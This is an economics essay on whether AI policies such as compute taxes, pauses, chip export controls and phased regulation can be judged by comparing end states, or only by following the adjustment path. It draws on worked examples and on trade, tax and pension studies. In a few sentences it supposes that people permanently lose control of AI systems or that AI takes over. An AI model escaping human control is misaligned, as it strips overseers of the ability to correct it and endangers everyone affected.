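# Judging AI policy by its end state or by the path to it

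## What economists compare, and why AI policy raises a doubt

Economists most often use a method called comparative statics to work out what a change in policy will do. They start with a market or a whole economy in equilibrium, a state in which nobody has reason to change what they do, so it persists until something outside changes. Then they change one thing, such as a tax rate, find the new equilibrium, and compare it with the old one. This comparison omits what happens while people are still adjusting to the policy.

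The omission rarely matters much for a small change in a sales tax, but it may matter a great deal for policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals limit compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Others apply to frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given date. Many supporters of such policies fear accidents or misuse on a very large scale, and such a disaster could happen during the months or years that the method skips. Is it enough to judge an AI policy by its end state, or does an assessor have to follow the path to it?

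### Where the method comes from

The British economist Alfred Marshall wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that time is a main reason economic questions are hard to study. He proposed breaking a question into parts by temporarily setting aside the inconvenient causes in "a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (other things being equal) and studying the rest.

Marshall used the price of fish as an example. The weather changes it from day to day. A cattle plague that makes meat scarce for a year or two raises it for longer, because fishermen have only their existing boats and any old vessels they can put back into use. If people permanently lose their taste for meat, yards build more boats, more men train as fishermen, and the price may settle below where it began, provided the sea does not run short of fish. The same increase in demand can therefore raise the price for some years and lower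 it in the long run, so an economist who looked only at the long run would miss the higher prices people pay in the meantime.

The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Statics* credits Marshall with introducing the method, though the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had used supply-and-demand diagrams to study who bears a tax about twenty years earlier. Extending the method to many markets at once took longer. Léon Walras wrote equations for the equilibrium of a whole economy in the 1870s. But John Hicks complained in *Value and Capital* (1946, first published in 1939) that Walras never explained what would happen if tastes or resources changed, and set out to find these "laws of change". Paul Samuelson then made comparative statics a standard mathematical procedure in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Backhouse (2015) judges in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* that Samuelson's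 book, with its tools for generating comparative-statics results, came to define how most economists did theory. Robert Lucas taught himself from the early chapters of *Foundations* in 1960 and applied the techniques to the problems Milton Friedman posed in his course at Chicago.

Economists like comparative statics because it requires little information. The encyclopedia article *Statics and Dynamics in Economics* gives the example of a firm that grows timber and must choose when to fell it. A few lines of calculus show that a higher interest rate makes earlier felling pay. The firm's adviser can reach that conclusion knowing only the signs of certain quantities, not their sizes. Evidence that a tax cut will raise employment can likewise be useful to a government even when nobody can tell by how much. The article ranks comparative statics among the most fruitful parts of economics for this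 reason, but it also acknowledges a drawback, which is that the economist considers a process that takes time and "disregards everything but its end points".

### A tax on rented compute

Suppose a government taxes the computing capacity that AI developers rent from companies that own chips. At a rent of P per unit, developers want 100 − P units, and owners offer P − 20 units once they have had time to buy or retire chips. Without the tax, the market clears where 100 − P = P − 20, which gives a rent of 60 and a quantity of 40.

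Now the government collects a tax of 10 on every unit rented. If developers pay P, owners keep P − 10, so they offer (P − 10) − 20, or P − 30, units. Setting 100 − P equal to P − 30 gives P = 65. Developers pay 65, owners keep 55, and the quantity is 35. An economist using comparative statics would report that the tax costs each side 5 per unit and cuts the use of compute by an eighth.

None of this has happened on the day the tax starts, because owners have already bought their chips and the stock stays at 40 until some wear out. Marshall distinguished between short periods, over which people take their equipment as practically fixed, and long ones, over which they adjust it to what they expect to sell. As long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, an owner does better renting out a chip than leaving it idle, so all 40 units stay on the market. Developers will take 40 units only at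 a rent of 60, so they go on paying 60 while owners keep 50 and at first bear the whole tax.

But at 50 a unit, it no longer pays to replace every chip. Owners let the stock shrink, which raises the rent.

| | Units rented | Developers pay | Owners keep | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The day the tax starts | 40 | 60 | 50 | 400 |
| When the stock has fallen to 38 | 38 | 62 | 52 | 380 |
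| After full adjustment | 35 | 65 | 55 | 350 |

Comparative statics compares only the top and bottom rows. It is one form of end-state comparison, which is any assessment that judges a policy only by the situation after everyone has adjusted. Those two rows don't show that owners lose 10 per unit at first, twice their eventual loss, which could ruin a company that borrowed heavily to buy chips. They also don't show that a government hoping to reduce the computing available to frontier developers gets no reduction on the first day.

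They also will not learn how long any of it takes, because the two rows would be the same whether the stock fell to 35 in six months or six years. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch (1992), in *Statics and Dynamics in Economic Theory*, an essay first published in Norwegian in 1929, made this omission the defining feature of static analysis. His test is to imagine each observed price and quantity written on its own card. The analysis is static if shuffling the cards would not affect it, and dynamic if their order matters.

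The middle rows of the table cover the adjustment period, the time between a policy's announcement and when behaviour settles. The period begins with the announcement because owners who know a tax is coming can cancel chip orders before they owe anything. The path is the sequence of states the world passes through during that period, here the fall from 40 units to 35 and the accompanying changes in rent.

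If the market then stays at 35 units, with owners replacing each chip that wears out, it has reached a steady state. A steady state is an equilibrium of a model that runs over time, in which quantities stay constant or grow at constant rates. Marshall said that his own version, the "stationary state", was full of movement, like a population whose average age never changes although every person in it grows older. Hicks distrusted the idea, arguing that the theory shows that an economy in a stationary state would stay there, but gives no indication that any real economy is moving towards one.

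The baseline path is what would happen over time without the policy. In the example so far it is flat, at a rent of 60 and a quantity of 40. Suppose instead that demand is growing, and that by the time owners have adjusted, developers want 140 − P units. Without the tax, the rent would then be 80 and the quantity 60. With the tax, developers pay 85 and rent 55 units. Someone who compares the quantity before the tax with the quantity after it sees a rise from 40 to 55 and may conclude that the tax failed. Compared with the baseline path, the tax has cut compute by 5 units, as it did when demand was flat.

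### The doubt about AI policy

Governments and companies can act on frontier AI in many ways besides a tax, and four of them raise the problem of the path especially clearly. In a pause or slowdown, developers stop training more capable models for a time, or train them more slowly. Under chip export controls, a government bans sales of advanced AI chips to buyers in certain other countries, or requires a license for them. In a restricted release, a developer gives only selected users access to a powerful model, or limits what they can do with it, before or instead of offering it to everyone. Under phased-in regulation, some of developers' duties start years before others.

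Each of these has costs along the way, and some of those costs are familiar. Adam Michael Bauer and Gernot Wagner compare the spread of AI with the shift to clean energy. They regard the long-run gains from both as clear, but warn that the shorter-term effects of a badly managed transition could be "wildly disruptive". They cite a BlackRock Investment Institute estimate that building AI infrastructure could add up to half a percentage point to inflation over ten years before productivity gains begin to hold prices down. An economist can add up a cost like that and weigh it against the later gain, much as one could total the chip owners' early losses in the table.

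Rapid change makes the calculation harder. *We Must Act Now*, a recent statement by a large group of economists, says that AI may change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a far shorter time. David Henderson's *This is something* reprints the statement beneath a joke about politicians who reason that something must be done and so do whatever is to hand. One can accept that criticism and still take the point about speed seriously. If a market needs five years to settle and its circumstances change every year, it never reaches the end state that the economist is comparing.

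Events during adjustment can also change which end state the world reaches, which economists call path dependence. For example, people who trade before prices have settled end up owning different things than they otherwise would, so the prices that finally clear the market depend on those early trades. According to HET Website's *Stability Theory*, an online history of the subject, Nicholas Kaldor was perhaps the first to alert economists to path dependence, in 1934, and Don Patinkin took it up again in 1956.

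A report from the research organisation RAND applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. In RAND's model, a bloc of countries with an early lead can put its AI to work, reinvest the proceeds in hardware, and pull further ahead until falling behind becomes "essentially permanent" for its rivals. Under other conditions in the model, the rivals catch up, so a permanent lead is only a possibility. That possibility means a chip control that delays a rival by two years might have no lasting effect or might decide the outcome permanently, depending on when the delay comes.

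The most serious doubt concerns irreversible loss, which would prevent a policy from ever reaching its intended end state. With the compute tax, the market still reached 35 units after an uncomfortable adjustment period. But if a catastrophe killed most people during the adjustment period, or people permanently lost control of AI systems, the merits of the end state would no longer matter. Even a one-in-four chance of such a loss would reduce the expected value of an end state worth 100 to 75.

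The baseline path has dangers too, so this is not in itself an argument for or against intervention. Two paths could lead to the same situation in ten years, with the same models in use under the same rules. Developers might race and release each model as soon as it runs, or they might test for longer at every stage. The two paths would be equal in an end-state comparison, but most people would want to know which one they were on.

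### The economist's first reply

Economists have had an answer to such complaints since the nineteenth century. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that it is much easier to find the point at which a pendulum will come to rest than to calculate how fast it will move on the way there. Francis Edgeworth went further and put the path to equilibrium outside the science. He argued that buyers and sellers can arrive at an equilibrium by many routes, so a theorist who describes one has shown "a way, not the way". HET Website quotes both men, and their point applies fairly easily to AI. Forecasting the path after a pause would require guessing what rival developers, foreign governments and chip makers will do month by month, and an early mistake would spoil every later step.

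The second part of the reply is that the effects of many policies settle quickly. Frisch thought static analysis best suited to cases where people react so fast that the time they take can be ignored. Marshall ignored the weather when he studied the effect of a cattle plague on the fish market, since good and bad days soon cancel out. In *Static analysis and the focus on equilibrium*, an extract from a 2011 book, the critic Steve Keen objects that economists simply assume the market will settle and treat the disorder before it does as "a short-term sideshow". That is a fair description of the habit, but the habit does little harm when the policy is an ordinary tax on an ordinary good. A government that insisted on fully forecasting the path before every such decision would put in a great deal of effort and learn very little.

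For AI policy, the two parts of the reply are not equally strong. The path is certainly hard to forecast, but an assessor who leaves out the adjustment period for that reason is treating its effects as zero without evidence. Where there is path dependence, the difficulty doesn't justify ignoring the path at all, because nobody can forecast the end state without some view of the path.

An assessor can check whether a policy's effects settle quickly, and the answer may differ between quantities in the same market. The price of renting compute can change in a day, while the stock of chips takes years to run down. The speed of adjustment also has to be judged against how quickly the harm could happen. Three months is a short time to adjust to a tax, but it is a long time if a thief could copy a dangerous model in an afternoon.

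## Testing whether a comparison of end states is enough

Anyone who judges a policy by its end state assumes that exactly one end state exists, that the market moves towards it, and that events along the way don't change it. They also assume that the market adjusts quickly relative to the period they care about, and that losses during the adjustment are small and reversible. An AI policy may meet some of these conditions and fail others, and some failures damage the comparison much more than others.

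### Will the market get there?

In the compute example, a tax of 10 per unit moved the equilibrium rent from 60 to 65. That calculation found the rent at which demand equals supply, but nothing in it shows that the rent will actually go there. Economists usually fill the gap with a simple rule for how prices move:

dP/dt = k(D − S)

Here dP/dt is the rate at which the price P changes, D is the quantity buyers want at that price, S is the quantity sellers offer, and k is a positive number that measures how strongly the price reacts. When buyers want more than sellers offer, the price rises.

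To keep the sums short, suppose chip owners can change what they offer at once. Under the tax, developers want 100 − P units and owners offer P − 30, so the rule becomes

dP/dt = k(130 − 2P) = −2k(P − 65)

The rent rises when it is below 65 and falls when it is above. If it starts at 60, it follows P(t) = 65 − 5e^(−2kt), so the initial gap of 5 shrinks towards zero.

The same reasoning works for other markets. D′ and S′ are the slopes of demand and supply, or the change in each quantity when the price rises by one. Near an equilibrium price P*, the price P changes at a rate of roughly k(D′ − S′)(P − P*). The gap between P and P* therefore closes only if D′ − S′ is negative, which is the stability condition. In the compute market, D′ − S′ is −1 − 1, or −2.

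Samuelson noticed that the same slopes appear in comparative statics. Suppose buyers want *a* more units at every price. At the new equilibrium, D + *a* = S, and differentiating this condition shows that the price changes by 1/(S′ − D′) for each extra unit. Stability requires S′ − D′ to be positive, so an economist who assumes the market is stable can conclude that extra demand raises the price, without measuring either slope. Samuelson called this link the correspondence principle. Honkapohja (2003) traces it to papers of 1941 and 1942 and describes it as a standard tool of the following decades.

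The principle also shows how comparative statics can fail in an unstable market. Suppose owners offered less compute as the rent rose, 160 − 2P units, as some well-paid people choose to work shorter hours. With no tax and demand of 100 − P, the equilibrium is still a rent of 60 and a quantity of 40. If demand rises by 10, setting 110 − P equal to 160 − 2P gives a rent of 50, so comparative statics predicts that extra demand will make compute cheaper. But at a rent of 60, developers now want 50 units and owners offer 40. The shortage pushes the rent up, and by the time the rent reaches 70 the shortage has grown from 10 units to 20, so the market keeps moving away from the calculated equilibrium of 50.

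Real economies have many markets, which makes the stability of an equilibrium harder to check. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, offers a way to narrow the search. In the simplest case, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1. Any equilibrium that is stable under a natural kind of adjustment, such as prices moving in the direction of excess demand, has an index of +1. McLennan concludes that economists can ignore equilibria with any other index as descriptions of the real world. An assessor can therefore discard those equilibria without following any path, although an index of +1 does not guarantee that the market will reach the equilibrium.

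The equilibrium calculation does not contain k, so it cannot show how quickly the taxed market approaches equilibrium. If k is a monthly rate, half of the remaining gap closes every 0.69/(2k) months, which is about three and a half months if k is 0.1 and almost three years if k is 0.01. An assessor has to estimate the speed from other evidence, such as how long chips last or how long it takes to build a data centre.

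### When the route changes the destination

The price rule depends on an unstated assumption that trades made before the price settles have no lasting effect. Franklin Fisher, an economist at MIT, criticized this assumption at length in *Disequilibrium Foundations of Equilibrium Economics* (1983). Path dependence can arise, for example, when firms build factories because of a temporary price and still own them after it changes.

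Suppose the early losses from the compute tax bankrupt the owners who borrowed heavily, and one rich rival buys all the chips. A single owner gains by holding back supply to keep the rent up. With the same demand and costs, it would supply about 23 units at a rent of about 77, instead of 35 units at 65. Nobody could find that outcome by comparing equilibria of the market as it stood before the tax.

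Fisher proved that an economy with such trades would settle down, provided that people stop finding unexpected opportunities for profit, a condition he called "no favorable surprise". That condition is hard to meet in an industry where each generation of models has opened up uses that few people had planned for.

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist, went further in *History versus Equilibrium* (1974). She argued that economists who describe a move from one equilibrium to another treat time as if it were space, where a traveller can go from A to B and back. In history, people act on uncertain expectations and cannot go back and act differently once they learn better. Applied in full, her argument would rule out nearly all comparative statics, including the many uses that work well. A narrower version is more helpful, in which an assessor asks whether cancelling the policy would restore the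 earlier situation. If a government repeals the compute tax after ten years, owners buy more chips and the market returns to 40 units, but lifting an export ban after ten years does not remove any foreign chip industry that grew up in the meantime.

### The case for comparing equilibria

Economists who defend the method no longer have to assume a single, well-behaved equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, developed an approach that uses only the order of outcomes, higher or lower, and not slopes. It works for abrupt changes, such as a ban, and when there are several equilibria. Roughly, if a policy makes everyone choose less of something for any given behaviour by others, both the lowest and the highest equilibrium fall.

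The approach suits situations in which one participant doing more gives the others a reason to do more, which economists call strategic complementarity. Roberts and Milgrom (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, include arms races and competition in research and development among their examples. They show that the highest and lowest equilibria of such a game are also the upper and lower bounds on the choices that rational players could defend. An assessor can therefore find the limits of the participants' behaviour without knowing exactly how they reason.

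In a simple model, two AI labs each choose a speed of development between 0 and 10. Each lab moves at 2 if its rival's speed is below 5, and at 8 otherwise. The model has two equilibria, with both labs at 2 or both at 8. A tax on large training runs lowers these responses to 1 and 7, so it slows both labs by 1 whichever equilibrium they are in.

Echenique (2002), in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, showed that when a change pushes choices upwards, the learning process that follows also moves upwards. In such cases, comparing equilibria gives the same direction as following the adjustment. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, added that some comparisons showing the opposite direction must have selected unstable equilibria. These results largely justify comparing only equilibria when all one needs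 is the direction of an effect.

But they cover only participants who adapt to what others have been doing, and people can also react to the announcement of a future policy. Suppose the two labs are both at 2 when the government announces the tax, a year before it takes effect. One lab speeds up to 6 to finish a training run before it has to pay. Its rival responds by going to 8, and the first lab follows. When the tax arrives, both settle at 7. The tax has still lowered each equilibrium by 1, but the labs have gone from 2 to 7.

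How people adapt also matters. *Basins of Attraction* compares two common learning rules. Under one, people switch to the best reply to what others are doing now. Under the other, strategies that do better than average spread through the population. In symmetric games with two actions, both rules lead from the same starting point to the same equilibrium. With three actions, there are games in which the rules almost always lead to different equilibria. An assessor who finds several equilibria therefore needs evidence about how developers make decisions.

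Michael Mussa, writing about tariff cuts in the 1980s, defended the method on the question of timing. Many governments prefer to remove a tariff in stages, because moving workers and machines to other industries costs more when done quickly. Mussa replied that the people who bear those costs already have good reason to spread out the move. An abrupt tariff cut changes prices immediately, but it doesn't force anyone to move overnight, and phasing it in just keeps misleading prices in place for longer. To justify a gradual reform, a government has to point to a distortion in the adjustment itself, such as wages that don't fall, leaving people unemployed, or banks that refuse to lend to sound firms.

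This is a useful discipline for AI policy, where people often recommend a gradual approach simply because it sounds prudent. One clear distortion is that a developer that rushes bears only part of the harm a disaster would cause, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as one of the separate forces behind a race. But such a distortion does not always favour going slowly, because a long phase-in prolongs the danger if current practice is dangerous.

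### What equilibrium models reveal about AI policy

Comparing end states can also reveal effects that someone watching events month by month would probably miss. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer moves first, the specialist builds on its work, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

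In their basic example, two companies split revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue. (Performance follows the same rules separately, so this calculation omits it.) Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, which gives the product a safety level of 0.5. Each company collects 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625, and keeps 0.1875.

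Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.4, which is below the current level of 0.5. The developer can now stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 anyway. The developer then collects half of 0.4 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that the model always has such a minimum when costs take this general form and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation.

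Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, each adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, collects 0.5 and keeps 0.25. That is more than each keeps without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. The companies could not get there by informal agreement, because each would gain by leaving some of the work to the other.

A regulator who watched only the path might be slow to notice that the policy was backfiring. A developer's existing model would still include the safety work already done on it, so the decline would begin with the next model. Inspectors would find every product in compliance, even after the decline began.

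*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) compares equilibria of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. In UChicago Harris's summary of the research (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

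The most important result for compute policy is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety where there are few competitors, because firms can then invest in safety as well as speed. A limit on compute could therefore delay AGI in a concentrated industry and still make it more dangerous when it arrives. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) also finds effects in both directions. Competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

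These models are good at showing which incentives a rule creates, but they are less useful for studying the move from one equilibrium to another. If a government decides to cut the number of developers from five to two, those that expect to be shut out may hurry to finish first. Comparing a five-firm industry with a two-firm industry leaves out this transition.

### More than one end state

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle at either of two levels of capital stock. AI equipment does work that people used to do, which shifts income towards the owners of capital. Owners save more as they get richer, and their saving lowers the interest rate, which makes a large stock of equipment affordable to maintain. In the paper's illustrative example, the two levels are 1.15 and 1.53, with a threshold between them at 1.28. The economy can reach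 the higher level unaided if its capital stock is above the threshold, but returns to the lower level if it is below.

If investors value AI equipment correctly, an economy that starts with a capital stock of 1.15 stays there. It needs a period of excessive optimism to move higher. High valuations encourage investment, and if the capital stock passes the threshold of 1.28 before investors are disappointed, it keeps rising to 1.53. Caballero runs the example twice, both times starting from the belief that AI equipment will earn an extra 5 percentage points a year. The transition succeeds when evidence takes 20 years to halve that belief, but fails when it takes one year, and the capital stock falls back to 1.15.

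These numbers illustrate how a temporary policy could have permanent effects, though they are not estimates of the real economy. Suppose a government halts the construction of data centres for a year. If the capital stock is at 1.45, the economy will still be above the threshold afterwards, even if a twentieth of the equipment wears out. If the stock is at 1.20, investors' optimism may fade during the halt and the economy may never reach the higher level. Comparing end states can show what is at stake, which is a capital stock a third larger and higher wages, but predicting which outcome will follow requires knowing when the halt begins and what investors believe.

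Models of the AI race can have the same feature. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), both developers racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses very rapidly.

### No end state at all

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more radical objection. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he sets out two principles that economists accept. When the number of workers grows, wages do not stay low, because people find new productive things to do. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price does not stay high, because factories expand and become more efficient. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies that its price should stay high and the second that it should stay low.

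Byrnes concludes that the market would never reach equilibrium. While the price was high, manufacturers would rush to build more chips and robots. While it was low, AGI would rush to find new profitable things to do. Supply and demand would keep growing in response to each other, and he expects the economy to grow by far more than 100% a year as a result. This forecast sets aside the possibility that AI takes over, which he considers more likely. One commenter on the essay objected that the price depends on which curve shifts more. Byrnes answered that each curve would settle if the other stopped moving, but that both would keep moving.

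*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay by the economist Brian Albrecht, responds to a different forecast, in which layoffs and AI investment feed each other without limit. It points out that prices limit this spiral, since a larger supply lowers prices and lower prices increase the quantity people buy. This is the stability condition in everyday words, and it is a good answer to forecasts that ignore prices. But it doesn't quite answer Byrnes's argument, in which prices work normally and the curves themselves keep moving.

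Growth theory offers a better reply, because quantities can keep growing in equilibrium. Suppose demand for compute and the supply of it both double every year at any given rent. Without the tax, the rent stays at 60 while the quantity goes from 40 to 80 to 160. With the tax, the rent stays at 65 and the quantity goes from 35 to 70 to 140. Growth of 100% a year does not alone make these two steady states harder to compare, and the tax still cuts the use of compute by an eighth.

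The disagreement then depends on whether the rate of growth settles. If AI speeds up the production of more AI, the economy might double in a year, then in six months, then in three, with no steady state to compare. Byrnes expects the process to run until factories and solar cells cover the Earth's surface. That may count as an end state, but it is little help in judging a licensing rule due to start next year. An assessor who finds this scenario plausible has to pick a date and compare what happens up to then with and without the policy.

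### Speed, losses and the result of the test

Even when a market passes all the earlier checks, an assessor can estimate how much slow adjustment matters. In the original example, the tax eventually cuts compute by 5 units. An immediate cut of that size would total 50 unit-years over a decade. If half of the remaining adjustment happens every six months, the true total is about 46, and the end-state comparison is off by 7%. If half of the remaining adjustment happens every five years, the true total is only about 23, and more than half of the estimated reduction does not happen within the decade.

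An assessor can subtract recoverable losses on the way from the benefits of the end state, but cannot treat an irreversible loss like that.

The table applies the same distinction to all six questions. "Incomplete" means the assessor can keep the comparison and add to it. "Wrong" means the policy may not lead to the end state in the comparison at all.

| Question | If the answer is no, the comparison is | What the assessor needs |
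|---|---|---|
| Does an end state exist? | Wrong | The path up to a chosen date, with and without the policy |
| Is there only one? | Incomplete | The starting point, and how people adjust |
| Does the market move towards it? | Wrong | A tested rule for how prices or behaviour change |
| Is it the same whatever happens on the way? | Wrong | The events that could change the outcome, and their timing |
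| Is adjustment fast relative to the horizon? | Incomplete | Costs and benefits year by year |
| Are losses on the way small and reversible? | Incomplete if people can recover, wrong if they cannot | The size of the losses, and the chance of never reaching the end state |

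## What economists found when they calculated the whole path

Many economists study the adjustment period. In work on trade, taxes and pensions, they often build a model that runs over time, find its steady states before and after a reform, and then calculate every year in between. Comparing the steady states and calculating the whole path use the same model, so the difference between the two results measures what the end-state comparison left out.

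### Adding up good years and bad ones

To compare a path with an end state, an economist has to turn many years into one number. The usual measure, which Robert Lucas used in 1987, is the percentage by which people's consumption in the old steady state would have to rise, every year and forever, to make them as well off as the reform does. Later years count for less. A common choice is to give each year 4% less weight than the year before, which puts about a third of the total weight on the first ten years and more than half on the first twenty.

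A simplified version shows where the errors come from. Suppose a reform changes consumption by S percent at once. Consumption then moves towards a final change of L percent, and half of the remaining gap closes every h years. If we ignore the fact that extra consumption is worth more to people who have little, the average gain over the whole path is

L + w(S − L), where w = 0.04 / (1 − 0.96 × 0.5^(1/h))

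An end-state comparison gives only L, so it is too favourable when consumption starts below its final level and too unfavourable when it starts above. The weight w is about 0.08 if half the remaining gap closes each year, and about 0.38 if closing half of it takes ten years.

### Trade: too high in one model, too low in another

Ravikumar, Santacreu and Sposi (2017), in *Capital Accumulation and Dynamic Gains from Trade*, modelled 93 countries and fitted the model to trade, prices and output in 2011. They then cut trade barriers everywhere by 55%, enough to raise world trade from 50% to 100% of world GDP. Comparing only the steady states before and after the cut, they found a gain of 18% for the United States and 53% for Greece, the median country. The gains fell to 11% and 32% when they included the path between the steady states. In every country, the gain calculated over the whole path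 was about 60% of the steady-state gain.

The gains shrink because people have to build the extra capital first. Freer trade makes machinery cheaper and raises the return on it, so households invest heavily and consume less for a while. Consumption in Greece initially drops by 5%, and the capital stock takes about ten years to get halfway to its new level. Putting −5, 53 and ten years into the formula above gives an average gain of 31%, close to the 32% in the full model.

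The 60% ratio depends on the model's assumptions. In one variation, Ravikumar and colleagues made households invest a fixed share of their income. Consumption in Greece immediately rose by about 10%, but capital took twice as long to adjust, and the ratio stayed near 60%. When they also fixed the price of machinery relative to consumer goods, the ratio rose to 82%. When they instead held the capital stock constant, as many trade models do, they found a much larger error in the opposite direction. The gains along the full path were three times those in that static calculation.

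Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl (2014), in *Trade adjustment dynamics and the welfare gains from trade*, found a very different result for a tariff cut between two countries. Firms in their model must invest for several years to become good exporters, and new exporters commonly lose money for the first three years. Trade responds 2.9 times as strongly in the long run as in the short run. Even so, consumption rises above its new steady-state level before settling there, and the welfare gain is almost 15 times the long-run change in consumption.

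The gain comes from firms putting resources into exporting rather than into creating new firms. In effect, the economy starts with more firms than it will need and can draw on them for a while. In another version of the paper from the same year, Alessandria and colleagues add that a comparison of steady states can show a loss from a reform that makes people better off. In the version published in 2021, they explain that trade grows so slowly that its long-run effects are heavily discounted and do not decide the result.

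The simplified formula can produce all three outcomes. The first row below uses the figures for Greece, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Change in consumption at the start | Final change | Average gain if half the gap closes every year | Average gain if that takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | +53% | +49% | +31% |
| +3.75% | +0.1% | +0.4% | +1.5% |
| +3.75% | −0.1% | +0.2% | +1.4% |

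In the second row, slow adjustment makes the true gain fifteen times the final change. In the third row, people end up slightly poorer than they began but still gain overall, because the good years come first.

In *Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?*, Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap. They calculated transitions for 30 countries, and the path changed the gains from trade by only about 9–15%. In their main model, firms take time to enter foreign markets, but there is no stock of machinery to build up, which probably explains part of the difference from Ravikumar and colleagues. Boehm and colleagues conclude that a simple steady-state formula is a useful approximation, which seems right for their model.

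They also found that comparing steady states overstates the gains from opening to trade and understates the losses from closing to it. When a country opens, its firms have to spend money on becoming exporters. When it closes, its exporting operations become useless and it has to build up domestic firms to replace imports. A country that imposes a barrier and later removes it would pay for adjustment twice, even though its first and last steady states would be the same.

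### Capital taxes: who pays for the better end state

A tax on income from capital discourages saving, so abolishing it should eventually raise a country's capital and output. In *Capital Taxation and Accumulation in a Life Cycle Growth Model*, Summers estimated that a complete shift to taxing consumption might raise steady-state output by as much as 18% and consumption by 16%. These figures leave out the years in which people consume less to build the extra capital.

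Lucas made the best-known case of this kind in 1990. *An Analysis the Effect of Capital Taxation on Allocation of Resources* describes his model as having a single representative household and a government that replaces the tax on capital income with a higher tax on wages. Lucas found that taxing capital did great harm. Laitner (1995), in *Quantitative Evaluations of Efficient Tax Policies for Lucas' Supply Side Models*, extended the analysis to the transition and calculated that a 25% cut in capital taxes, made in carefully designed steps, would raise welfare by 1–1.5%. Because this reform is smaller than abolition, the result does not show how much the transition would reduce the gain from abolition in Lucas's model.

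Including the transition can also change which policy looks best. The standard result in models like these is that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. But Gruner and Heer (2000), in *Optimal Flat-Rate Taxes on Capital*, followed the transition in Lucas's model and found that the best rate was above zero when the government had to keep one constant tax rate and balance its budget.

A model with one household cannot show who wins and who loses. Domeij and Heathcote (2004), in *On The Distributional Effects Of Reducing Capital Taxes*, compared such a model with one in which households differ in wealth and face income risks they cannot insure against. Cutting capital taxes brought large gains in the single-household model, but with unequal households it redistributed so much during the transition that most households could expect large losses and only a minority would support the cut.

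In an earlier version, Domeij and Heathcote (2000) calculated that a government giving every household equal weight would keep the existing US rate, which they put at 39.7%. If people could insure fully against risks to their income, it would cut the rate to about 30%. The two models differ in their households as well as in what happens during adjustment, so we cannot attribute the whole disagreement to the path. But the losses that turn most households against the reform do occur during the adjustment.

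Greulich, Laczó and Marcet (2022), in *Pareto-Improving Optimal Capital and Labor Taxes*, looked for a reform that would leave nobody worse off. Their model has two kinds of people, who differ in wealth and productivity at work. The best long-run tax on capital is again zero. But for both groups to gain, the government first has to do the opposite, keeping capital taxes high and wage taxes low for 16 to 24 years.

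The more the reform favours workers, the longer capital taxes stay high. The government also runs deficits in the early years and never fully pays off the resulting debt, so the choice of path affects the end state too. These results depend on people believing a promise about taxes two decades away. Greulich and colleagues find that the promise would hold if overturning it required everyone's consent, but few governments have such a rule.

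### Pensions: one end state, three ways to reach it

Under a pay-as-you-go pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Conesa and Krueger (1999), in *Social Security Reform with Heterogeneous Agents*, modelled such a system in an economy like the United States. In their model, people start work at 20, retire at 65 and live to 85 at most. Pensions are half the average wage, and workers fund them with a payroll tax of about 10.7%.

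Conesa and Krueger consider three ways of closing the system. The government can stop all pensions after the first year, lower them by one percentage point of the average wage each year for 50 years, or pay them in full for 20 years and then stop. The end state is the same each time, with no payroll tax and no public pension. The reforms have very different effects on people who are already alive, as their rules imply:

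| | Stop after the first year | Reduce over 50 years | Stop after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone aged 70 in the first year | Loses the whole pension at 71 | Pension falls from 50% of the average wage to 35% by age 85 | Keeps the full pension to 85 |
| Someone aged 45 in the first year | Stops paying the tax, receives no pension | Pays a falling tax, receives 30% at 65 and 10% by 85 | Pays the full tax until retirement, receives no pension |
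| Someone born after the reform is complete | No tax, no pension | No tax, no pension | No tax, no pension |

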